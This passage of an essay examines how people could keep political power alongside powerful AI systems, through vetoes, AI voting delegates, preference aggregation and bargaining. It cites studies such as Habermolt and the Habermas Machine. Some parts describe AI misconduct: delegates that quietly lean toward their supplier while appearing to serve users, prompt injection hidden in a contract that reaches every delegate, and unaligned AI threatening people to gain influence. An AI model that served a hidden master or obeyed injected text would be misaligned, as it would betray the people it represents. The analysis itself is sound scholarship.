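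A human veto could work the same way. If C asked parliament for a law against deleting conscious minds, the people could block it to save electricity. Recent group vetoes and reserved seats have harmed outsiders too. The DUP used petitions of concern to stop five motions on same-sex marriage between 2011 and 2016. Bosnia reserved its presidency and upper house for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against a Roma and a Jewish citizen who wanted to stand for office.

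Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They accept that minds very different from ours may deserve different treatment, but do not extend this to close copies of human minds. Their main defence of human privileges is that a compromise can take very little from digital minds. They imagine giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds, which benefit from them far more efficiently than people do, and 0.01 per cent to humans. By the standard of total well-being, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. It could also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything themselves, provided that AI had made the world vastly richer. If total wealth had grown a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be 100 times all of today's wealth. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to the common view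 that societies may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people.

Another reply is that Calhoun's veto protected some people's power over others, whereas a veto over changes to people's own homes, food and water mostly protects them from the power of others. The distinction isn't always clear, since slave owners also claimed to be defending their property, and the people's 40 gigawatts could keep a great many digital minds alive. But it rules out a veto over every law and supports a narrower one, which a court could refuse to apply when people used it to deny someone else basic protection.

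The objection also has more force while people still own the AI systems and can switch them off, because a human veto then protects the stronger party, as Calhoun's did. Decades later, the same veto might protect a weak human minority from three systems that no longer need people. But people would have their best chance of obtaining the veto early, when it would be hardest to justify.

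## AI delegates that decide for a person

A veto helps people only if they notice the bills they would want to stop. Suppose the territory lets its ten million people veto any bill by referendum, and A, B and C respond by introducing 300 bills a week. Marta, a nurse, has time to read perhaps two. She could instead authorise an AI delegate to read them all and vote on her behalf.

The delegate would have to learn what Marta wants, predict how she would vote on a bill she has never seen, cast the vote, and adjust when she says it misjudged her. Researchers have built systems that do these things in simple settings, and mistakes can occur at every step.

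### From an interview to a vote

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate questions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and saves what seems worth remembering in a text file that serves as its memory. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a common position. The site then uses all the rankings to determine the winning statement. Users don't need to be present or know that the debate is happening. Once a week, the site emails them about one of their agent's actions, usually the one that another AI model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. They can edit or withdraw it.

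Marta's delegate could go wrong at any of these points. For example, a proposed law might halve electricity bills and give B the upper valleys. If the interview covered her household budget but not her water supply, the delegate's memory will record that she wants cheap power but nothing about rivers. The delegate then has to fill the gap, probably with whatever its training suggests people like her think. It also has to judge whether it knows enough to vote, and if it overrates its knowledge of her, it will vote when it should have asked her.

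Agents on Habermolt appear to fill gaps in this way. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a debate were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". The comparison is weak because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may hold more distinctive views. Agents with more text about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

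Only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but a delegate that votes 300 times a week would give Marta 300 votes to check. Correcting an agent on Habermolt also changes only what it does next, so earlier opinions based on the same mistake remain unless the user finds each one.

The site can't distinguish users who edit an opinion to fix the agent's mistake from those who have changed their minds. That difference would matter a great deal if the votes were binding. If Marta has changed her mind about the valleys, she is like any voter with regrets, but if her delegate misread her, she can reasonably claim that she never voted for the bill.

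### How often delegates get people right

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test of whether language models can predict people's policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.68 per cent of the time and most of the others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models generally did better than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's.

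These models are now several generations old. They were given each volunteer's age, sex, education, location and politics but none of the person's other choices, so two people with the same profile got the same predictions. A delegate with years of information about Marta should do better. Another weakness found in the study may be harder to overcome. All six of the main models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives, and graduates more accurately than people without a degree, even when they were trained on equal numbers of each.

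Uneven accuracy can do more damage than low accuracy. Suppose 52 per cent of the territory's people oppose a mine. If every delegate has a 77 per cent chance of voting as its person would, about 51 per cent of the delegates will vote against the mine, and it is still rejected. But if delegates are right for 75 per cent of opponents and 80 per cent of supporters, only 48.6 per cent will vote against it, and the mine goes ahead.

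Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by results rather than by whether it says what the person would have said. They compare the payoffs participants can expect when the person takes part with those they can expect when the representative takes the person's place. The smaller the largest gap across a set of decision procedures, the better the representative. Suppose Marta might have written three angry paragraphs, but her delegate writes one calm sentence. If the outcomes are equally good, the delegate has represented her perfectly by this standard.

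That is a sensible way to ignore differences of style, but it depends on which procedures the test includes. In a parliament where the human members can never change the result, any delegate would pass, even one that chose at random.

Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 British group discussions, with 2,290 participants in total. In each discussion, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a statement they might all accept. The participants then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms and tested them on people whose writing was not in the training data. One of these participants had warned that too severe a wealth tax would make rich people leave the country. The larger trained model produced the same objection, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

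When the trained models wrote criticisms in place of all the participants, the final statements scored about as well as the originals. Untrained models did clearly worse. The task was easier than the one Marta's delegate would face, because the models could read what each person had already written about the same question. AI models also did the scoring, so nobody asked the participants whether they felt represented. Jarrett and colleagues propose that designers use these representatives to test a procedure in simulation before using it on people, not to replace anyone.

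Company votes might be a place to try AI delegates in practice. People who own shares through a fund usually leave the voting to its managers. When the fund company Vanguard let some of its investors choose a voting policy, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns from interviews and questionnaires, explains its votes and accepts corrections. They haven't built this system yet, but they describe how it would count votes. Each representative would estimate the probability that its investor would support a proposal, and the fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by how much each investor owns.

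They leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before counting, and this choice can affect the result more than the accuracy of the predictions does. Suppose 1,000 investors with equal holdings each have a 60 per cent chance of supporting a climate proposal. Averaging the probabilities gives 60 per cent support, but rounding each one to a yes first makes support unanimous.

Fulay and colleagues also hope that representatives will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. Marta's delegate could then vote to save the valleys because Marta would want that if she knew where her water came from. But the delegate could also defend any vote she disliked as the choice of a better-informed Marta. She could not show that it was wrong unless it had to persuade her before voting.

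### Advising compared with deciding

A person can take an AI's advice and still make the decision, or let the AI decide. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a trading game with 243 people in 81 groups of three. Players took turns proposing trades of coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change. A *coach* commented on the move the player was considering. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also decline the help and play alone.

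In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible gain. Access to delegates raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for coaches and 0.6 for advisers. The result for delegates is only suggestive, because after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. For another game, 44 per cent of the players said they would choose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent no AI.

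Zhu and colleagues think that players with an adviser lost much of the benefit by changing or ignoring good suggestions. Time pressure may have made this worse. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to answer, which left little time to think about its advice. In a referendum that stayed open for a month, advisers might do as well as delegates. But if A, B and C set the pace, Marta might have even less time than the players did.

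The game also removed the hardest part of a delegate's job, working out what the person wants, because the model had the exact value of each chip to its player. Marta has no such list of values for clean water, cheap power and a quiet valley. The experiment gives some reason to let a delegate handle the tactics once she has set the aims, but no evidence that a delegate could set the aims for her.

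### How much people tell their delegates

Marta's delegate will also depend on how much trouble she takes to explain herself. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with a mathematical model in which two people each have a delegate and the group's decision is the average of what the delegates ask for. On average, a delegate asks for

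*w* × (what the person wants) + (1 − *w*) × (the AI model's default)

where *w* runs from 0, if the person has told it nothing, to 1, if the person has told it everything. Each person loses the square of the distance between the decision and what they wanted, plus the cost of explaining.

For example, Marta and a neighbour share a heating system, and the model's default is 20 degrees. With the cost that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, −ln(1 − *w*), the results are as follows:

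| What the two want | *w* for each | What the delegates ask for | Result | Result in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 22 | 1/2 | 21 and 21 | 21 | 22 |
| 22 and 18 | 3/4 | 21.5 and 18.5 | 20 | 20 |

The neighbours who both want 22 degrees get a lower temperature. Each relies partly on the other to make the case for 22, so both explain too little and the result falls towards the default. The neighbours who disagree explain more, because each has to stop the other from winning, and they get the temperature they would have had without delegates.

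Nobody in the model explains everything, because the model assumes that complete disclosure is infinitely burdensome. Delegates can still be worth using if taking part in person is burdensome enough. For the neighbours who both want 22 degrees, delegates are better if the burden of attending the meeting would be more than about 1.7 units for each of them, where one unit is the loss from being one degree off.

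Chen and colleagues consider only two people, but their formulas imply that if eight or more people all want 22 degrees, none of them gains enough from explaining their preference to make it worthwhile, so nobody does and the building stays at 20. In a vote of ten million people, the default would become the policy, and whoever trained the model would have chosen it. The problem is less severe for a real delegate, because Marta could explain her views once and benefit in thousands of votes. Even so, the result means a delegate should ask questions rather than wait for people to volunteer their views.

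### One person, one bot

Liat Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each bill and votes according to the citizen's opinions. Citizens decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in. Elected politicians would no longer be needed to make laws, because the agents could do the legislative work that citizens are too busy to do themselves.

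Lavi warns that people can fall for false information, and so can agents that read the same media, so the basic principles of the constitution should be hard to change. The system would also need to keep ballots secret. Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to keep digital secrets, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. The second point is weak, because people choose which opinions to post online, while a delegate also needs to know the ones they don't post. Lavi worries most that introducing the system would require leaders who are willing to give up their own power.

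Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that such a system would be desirable even if the delegates predicted people well. One of their objections is that it treats preferences as fixed. A delegate that works from an initial survey will keep voting on the preferences the person had when they took it, even if those preferences have since changed. They accept that asking people repeatedly could solve this. Habermolt already lets users change anything at any time, but so few do that the delegate would probably have to ask them again.

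Lazar and Manuali consider the loss of contact between opponents more fundamental. Marta might accept a smaller mine after an evening with a family who depend on mining, and the family might agree to keep it away from the river. Two delegates could reach the same compromise in a second, but Marta and the family would still think of each other as they did before. Lazar and Manuali also value political participation for its own sake, and people can't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine.

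How much people lose by delegating depends on what they would otherwise do. Nobody would have spent an evening discussing the week's 214th bill, and most of Vanguard's investors were not voting anyway. But people do argue about a few decisions, such as who gets the valleys, and there delegation would replace valuable discussion. The territory could let delegates vote on routine bills and require people to vote in person on land, power and the constitution. Somebody would then have to decide which bills were routine, and A, B and C would have a reason to make important bills look routine.

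Another objection is that the losers may have no reason to accept the result. After an ordinary election, they have one because they can see that more people voted for the other side. Lazar and Manuali argue that people have no such reason when an AI system has combined their opinions in a way that nobody can inspect. They extend the argument to delegates, where it seems weaker, because the votes can be counted as simply as in any election and each person can look up how their own delegate voted. But if the mine wins by 51 to 49 and a fifth of the delegates may have misread their owners, the people of the valley could reasonably refuse to believe that they lost.

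The territory could answer them with an audit. It would choose 10,000 people at random and have them vote directly, which would show what the whole population wanted to within about one percentage point. If the sample and the delegates disagreed, or the result was too close to call, everyone would vote directly. The audit would make a clear result easier to accept and reveal any bias in the delegates' predictions. People in the sample would need time to think about each question, so audits could cover only a small share of the territory's 300 bills a week.

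### Millions of delegates on one model

Giving everyone a separate delegate may not spread power, because the delegates may be only superficially separate. Political theorists have found a similar problem in *liquid democracy*, where people can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on along with their own. A few popular people can then collect a large share of the votes.

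Delegating votes can make decisions worse even when everyone chooses a delegate who knows more than they do. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether a dam is safe, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time because individual mistakes mostly cancel out, an example of the Condorcet jury theorem. If they all hand their votes to an engineer who is right 80 per cent of the time, the group will be right only that often. The computer scientists Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia proved a general version in 2021. If voters choose delegates using only what they know about the people around them, no rule for delegating can guarantee results that are never worse than direct voting and sometimes better. A rule that uses information about the whole network, and so can limit how many votes one person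 collects, can guarantee this under mild conditions.

AI delegates could concentrate power even if each had only one vote, so limiting the votes per delegate wouldn't help. If all 1,001 people used delegates that ran on one model and gave that model's answer about dams, the group would be right only as often as the model. Lazar and Manuali raise this concern when they ask whether delegates would think as differently from one another as the people they represent.

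Suppose 60 per cent of the territory's people use delegates that run on the same model, and an update makes one in twenty of those delegates switch from opposing a mine to supporting it. That moves 300,000 votes, enough to turn a 52 to 48 defeat for the mine into a 51 to 49 victory. Few people would notice, since 19 in 20 of the model's users would see no change in how their delegate votes.

A limit on each model's share of the delegates would reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much. Some Habermolt users ran their own agents, presumably on a wider range of models, and the opinions those agents wrote were just as similar to one another, with a similarity score of 0.747. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so different models may share many tendencies.

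A shared model also gives attackers a single target. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in text that it reads. The thesis simulates such attacks on AI-run deliberation, using data from a British experiment, and tests ways to detect and resist them. Every delegate in the territory would have to read the 60,000-page power contract, so one instruction hidden in it could reach all of them on the same day.

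### Who the delegate works for

A could avoid using hidden sentences by supplying the delegates itself. It runs the data centres, so it could offer everyone an excellent delegate for free. Without disobeying anybody, Marta's delegate could follow her views wherever her memory file made them clear and lean towards A everywhere else. The file would almost never include her views on a subject like power contracts.

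In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that the agents people use for shopping, searching and messages will by default be *platform agents*, which serve a company while appearing to serve the user. The large technology companies already have the users, data and money to build them. Kapoor and colleagues want people to have *agent advocates* instead. Despite the name, these would act for people as well as argue for them, so they are a kind of delegate.

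A person controls an agent of this kind by running it on their own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the company can't watch or alter it. This requires capable models that anyone may download and enough affordable computing power to run them. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to help provide both. They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking other people's agents, and to let users take their data with them when they change supplier. Marta could not easily leave A's delegate if she had to leave behind its ten years of memories about her.

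Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that many people may prefer a company's agent because it is more convenient, and that a firm that starts out loyal to its users may not stay loyal. Owning a delegate also determines only who may instruct it, not whether it follows those instructions faithfully. Kapoor and colleagues describe that technical problem as far from solved. And a delegate that Marta can afford to run may be much less capable than A, which would put her at a disadvantage whenever the two bargained.

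The law imposes *fiduciary duties* on lawyers and trustees because their clients must rely on their expertise. They must put the client's interests before their own and avoid conflicts of interest. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could carry credentials certifying that they meet this duty. In the territory, the supplier could have the duty too. A would then have an obvious conflict of interest over power contracts, and a court could bar it from supplying delegates that vote on them.

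Enforcing the duty would be harder. Fulay and colleagues point out that the law is unclear about who is responsible when an AI system misrepresents a shareholder, and that people find it hard to contest an algorithm's decision. If Marta complained about a single vote, A could call it an honest mistake, perhaps correctly.

A pattern across many users would be easier to prove. Suppose an inspector finds 1,000 votes in which A's delegates got their owners' wishes wrong on bills that affect A. If the mistakes were random and equally likely in either direction, about 500 would favour A, and rarely more than 530. A count of 700 would need explaining. It still might not prove disloyalty, because a model can be better at predicting one side for innocent reasons, as the Brazilian models were. The inspector would need to give another supplier's delegates the same voters and bills and see whether their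 mistakes also favoured A.

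## Combining human preferences into one mandate

Even if every AI delegate predicted its owner's choices perfectly, Marta's would argue for keeping the upper valleys and her cousin's would argue for selling them in return for cheaper power. When A, B and C ask what the people will accept, ten million delegates could give ten million different answers. The people could instead agree on a single *mandate*, a set of instructions that one representative takes into every negotiation for all of them.

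### One mandate or many

The threshold is 79 votes and the three systems have 78, so the people's veto in parliament holds only if all 22 human members vote the same way. If each member follows the wishes of a separate district, the systems need to win over just one.

Suppose the systems want a plan that is worth 150 to them and costs each of the 22 districts 10, or 220 in total. A representative with a mandate from all the districts would refuse, because the systems couldn't compensate everyone and still gain. With separate mandates, the systems can pay one district 11 for its vote. They keep 139, and the other 21 districts lose 210. The price could fall further, because a district that expects another one to sell its vote will lose 10 whatever it does, so it's better off taking a payment of 1.

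The members could promise to vote together, but they would first have to agree on what to vote for, and the systems could do a great deal while the members argued. A common mandate can also hide one district's loss. If a plan makes the valley district worse off by 50 and each of the other 21 districts better off by 5, a representative of the whole people might well accept it, and nobody would speak for the valley. A would also need to mislead only one representative instead of 22.

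Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider a similar question, whether people who disagree should share one AI system or have several. They compare it to choosing a restaurant, where a group that disagrees can split up so that nobody has to eat somewhere they hate. But a country can't split up so easily, and AI systems that serve different groups may come into conflict. The districts could probably decide separately on schools and parks, where one district's choice has little effect on the others. They need a common mandate on land, power and the constitution, where the AI systems can play the districts off against each other.

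### Rankings, weights and who sets them

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow examined rules that turn individual rankings of several options into one ranking for the group. He set some conditions that seem modest. The rule must work whatever rankings people have, and it must put all the options in a consistent order. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rule that meets all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

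An example adapted from Conitzer and colleagues shows the difficulty. In the territory, 23 members of a convention decide whether the mandate should put power, land or cash payments first.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Power | Land | Cash |
| 4 | Power | Cash | Land |
| 9 | Land | Cash | Power |
| 4 | Cash | Power | Land |
| 2 | Cash | Land | Power |

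Power beats land by 12 to 11, land beats cash by 13 to 10, and cash beats power by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and cash wins with 25 points to land's 24 and power's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates cash, which has the fewest first places, and power then beats land. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, power's over land, so land wins. Anyone who can choose the method after seeing the ballots can therefore determine the mandate.

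Arrow's theorem doesn't make a mandate impossible. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that groups have to relax the last condition and let other options affect how two options are ranked against each other, which leaves many usable rules. The convention should choose a rule before anyone knows which priority it favours. That may be difficult if A can predict all 23 ballots.

Rankings also leave out how much people care. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi deals with this, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply it to a machine that acts for several principals. A policy is *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. When the principals agree about the likely results of every policy, an efficient policy is one that maximises a weighted sum. For two principals this is

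*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

where each *U* measures how well a principal does and each *w* is the weight that the principal receives.

Suppose selling the valleys has a value of 20 to the people of the city and −30 to the people of the valleys. With equal weights, the sale doesn't happen. If the weights add up to 1, it happens when the city's weight is above 0.6. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that even a policy that serves one party and disregards the other is Pareto-optimal.

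The sum also requires measuring the city's gain and the valleys' loss in a common unit, and people have no agreed way to do that. It ignores how evenly a policy spreads its benefits. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the two halves' values gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second, so a rule that picks the highest product would choose the more equal option.

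People can't settle every question about how to combine their preferences by voting, because they would first have to decide who votes and how to count the votes. Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that the system's designers have to make these initial decisions themselves, since appealing to society's combined values would be circular. Giving all adults equal weight is probably the easiest choice to defend, because any other choice needs a reason why some people count for more.

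### Hidden votes in AI training

AI companies already combine people's preferences when they train models. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and the company uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores answers. The company then trains the AI system to give answers that score highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the formula that training is designed to minimise.

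Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make the rule for combining people's preferences explicit. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the answers and the rule combines the rankings before training. In another, a model predicts how a representative sample of the population would rate each answer, and the rule combines the predictions.

The rule for combining ratings affects whether people rate honestly. Suppose three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. If the first person gives it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 that person wants. The median is 6 either way, so the first person gains nothing by exaggerating.

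Halpern and colleagues survey later research on the voting rule implicit in combining people's preferences. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the usual method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. This favours answers that most people find acceptable, sometimes at the expense of distinctive ones.

A Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose somebody at the convention proposes a second version of the land mandate, and every member ranks it just below the first. With four options, first place is worth three points, and the original land mandate now beats cash by 47 points to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind. Copying is therefore a problem for options as well as voters, and language models can produce any number of paraphrases. Options can also differ only slightly in amount, such as mandates for 39 and 40 gigawatts,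 but most research on voting rules for AI treats options as an unstructured list, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

Another problem is that real reward models score every answer with the same limited formula. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second.

They also discuss *maximal lotteries*, which don't force the options into a single order. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option or lottery would beat it by majority vote on average. For the convention's original three options, the chances are 7 in 11 for land, 3 in 11 for power and 1 in 11 for cash. A lottery could work well for an AI system that answers the same question thousands of times, since each view would appear regularly. People would find it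 much harder to accept one for a single decision, such as whether to open a mine that will destroy a valley.

### Groups that expect different futures

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about what each policy will lead to. Critch and Russell give an example in which they disagree. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

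Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy has to settle bets like this at every step. At any moment, the machine chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂

where each *w* is a principal's starting weight and each *P* is the probability that the principal gave to what the machine has observed since. Each *E* is how well the action would serve the principal, judged by that principal's own beliefs. Influence therefore shifts towards whoever predicted events better.

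Suppose half the territory's people are optimists, who give A's new reactors an 80 per cent chance of working by 2040. The other half are doubters, who give them 20 per cent. Both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and the reactors work. The optimists' weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the doubters' 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. The people's representative would now accept a plan that made the optimists better off by 1 unit and the doubters worse off by 3. If the groups gave the same odds on a second question and the optimists were right again, the ratio would be 16 to 1.

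Both groups would have had reason to agree to this beforehand, since each expected to win. But the losers would probably no longer feel represented. Although they were wrong about reactors, they need homes and clean water as much as they did before, and their children never made the bet. Pitkin's requirement that people's wishes stay potentially relevant would be hard to satisfy at 16 to 1.

Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind depend on the parties remaining willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. Half the population might no longer be willing. A could then offer that half a separate deal, and the people would be divided again, which the common mandate was supposed to prevent.

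The result also assumes that the groups know each other's beliefs and have had the chance to change their minds. If they shared their evidence and came to agree, the weights would stop changing. But A builds the reactors and may know in advance whether they will work. If it knows they will, it could encourage the doubters to keep doubting, which would reduce their influence without breaking any rule.

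The mandate could set a minimum weight for every group, or exclude homes, water and basic power supplies from the bets. Either limit would reduce the gains the groups expect by their own forecasts, but that seems a reasonable sacrifice to keep the groups that lose the bets in the agreement. Critch's larger aim was to make sharing one machine attractive enough that nations wouldn't race to build rival ones, and they would have little reason to share a machine that may soon ignore their interests.

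### Finding statements that most people accept

The methods so far take people's views as given and combine them. Another approach is to look for a mandate that people with different views can all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

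The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that writes group statements for small groups. Members write their opinions and then criticise the mediator's draft, which it revises, as in the British discussions that Jarrett and colleagues used. To choose its drafts, the mediator has one language model write many possible statements and another predict how each member would rank them. It then uses these predictions in a simulated election, with a voting rule that near-identical statements can't distort by splitting the vote. The members also rank the leading statements themselves, before and after the revision.

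In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator and wrote statements to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators were trained amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine can outperform professionals.

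The discussions also changed what people thought. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides of a question, and this gap grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share of groups whose members were on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't grow when participants only read each other's opinions. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

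Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that biased statements caused this, but bias would presumably be harder to detect in a system that aimed to steer people.

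These groups had at most five discussants. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, warns that in much larger groups, seeking approval might produce short, bland statements. A mandate for "fair access to land and power" could win ten million votes and still leave the representative free to sign almost any agreement. The essay suggests working in layers instead. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could check the statements at every level.

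The territory would need seven such layers. If each layer adopted the view of six in ten, a view held by only 280,000 people could become the mandate if someone arranged the seating to favor it. Seating people at random would make this very unlikely, as would a machine that gave minorities due weight at each level.

*Generative social choice* also has language models write the options and predict how people would judge them, but it can produce several statements that together cover a group's range of views. Five statements that each represented about two million people might describe their views more accurately than one statement for everyone. The representative would then know what each group could accept, though somebody would still have to choose between the groups' positions when A made an offer.

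Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that such summaries should guide public debate and never make binding decisions. They hold that a people's will has no definite content apart from the procedures used to describe it, so a machine can't discover it as a pre-existing fact. But a mandate must be binding, or A, B and C can ignore it. The territory could respect the argument by letting a machine draft the mandate and making it binding only after the people approve it in a vote.

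### Manipulating what goes in

Even a perfect counting rule offers no protection if somebody can change who or what it counts. Baum distinguishes three things people could manipulate, either while designing the system or while it is in use: who counts, how the system measures their values, and how it combines them. This might happen in the territory as follows.

| What changes | In the design | In use |
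|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Leave seasonal workers in the valleys off the register | Tell valley voters the wrong date |
| What they appear to want | Ask about electricity bills but not about rivers | Flood the news with false stories about the valleys |
| How the system combines it | Draw districts that split the valley vote | Baum classes this as a change to the design |

In Baum's most extreme example, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI system that will follow the combined values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the system follows the killers' values. Past violence can also skew the combined values without anyone planning it. Baum argues that a system that counts only the living will undervalue nature and future generations, because Indigenous peoples tend to give both more weight and genocides reduced their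 numbers.

Banning all attempts to change people's values would not work, because it would also ban teaching and honest argument. Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, and that they can't derive it from the combined values the standard is meant to protect. Designers could instead give the AI system an ethical framework that doesn't depend on combining people's values, but then somebody has to choose it for everyone.

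The territory could base the mandate on the values that people recorded before a fixed date. This would remove part of the temptation to kill or deceive opponents, because nobody would gain by doing so after that date. But the mandate would also ignore everyone who had since changed their mind for good reasons, and everyone born later. Renewing it every ten years would include these people, but would also give A ten years to influence their answers.

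## Bargaining between representatives of unequal ability

A common mandate tells the people's representative what to ask for, but A, B and C still have to agree to it, and each of them may be far better at bargaining. Some AI researchers nonetheless expect people to do well if AI systems represent them too. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Humans start out owning much of the world's land, money and machinery.
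2. Loyal and very capable AI delegates will be cheap enough for everyone to have one.
3. If a strategy wins land or money for someone else, a delegate can copy it.
4. Humans will therefore keep about the share they started with.

### Copying a winning strategy

The third step is known as the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) defines it roughly as the claim that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them a similar amount of influence. He means flexible influence, which people can use later, once they have decided what they want.

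If the people in the territory split into two groups, each with 20 of their 40 gigawatts, there are five parties of equal size. If B finds a way to double its power supply, both human groups can do the same. No party gains a lasting advantage, so the people should still end up with about two-fifths of the power.

Christiano lists several exceptions. The most important is that people might be unable to build AI systems that share their goals. If engineers can build a superintelligence whose goal is mines but not one that shares human goals, then building one is a winning strategy only for B. Human fragility also gives B strategies that people can't copy. B could threaten to fill the air with toxic dust, but people couldn't make the same threat against B because it doesn't breathe. People who care less than an AI system about the distant future may also end up with less influence over it. In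 a comment on the essay, Christiano adds that some people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed sensible at the time.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, objects that people can't copy a complex strategy they don't understand. If Marta's delegate does only what she would approve of now, it will repeat her mistakes, and a rival without those limits will pull ahead. Christiano answers that she could give her delegate a broader instruction, such as to acquire influence she can use to get what she wants. She then wouldn't need to understand its tactics, but she would depend even more on its understanding of her wishes.

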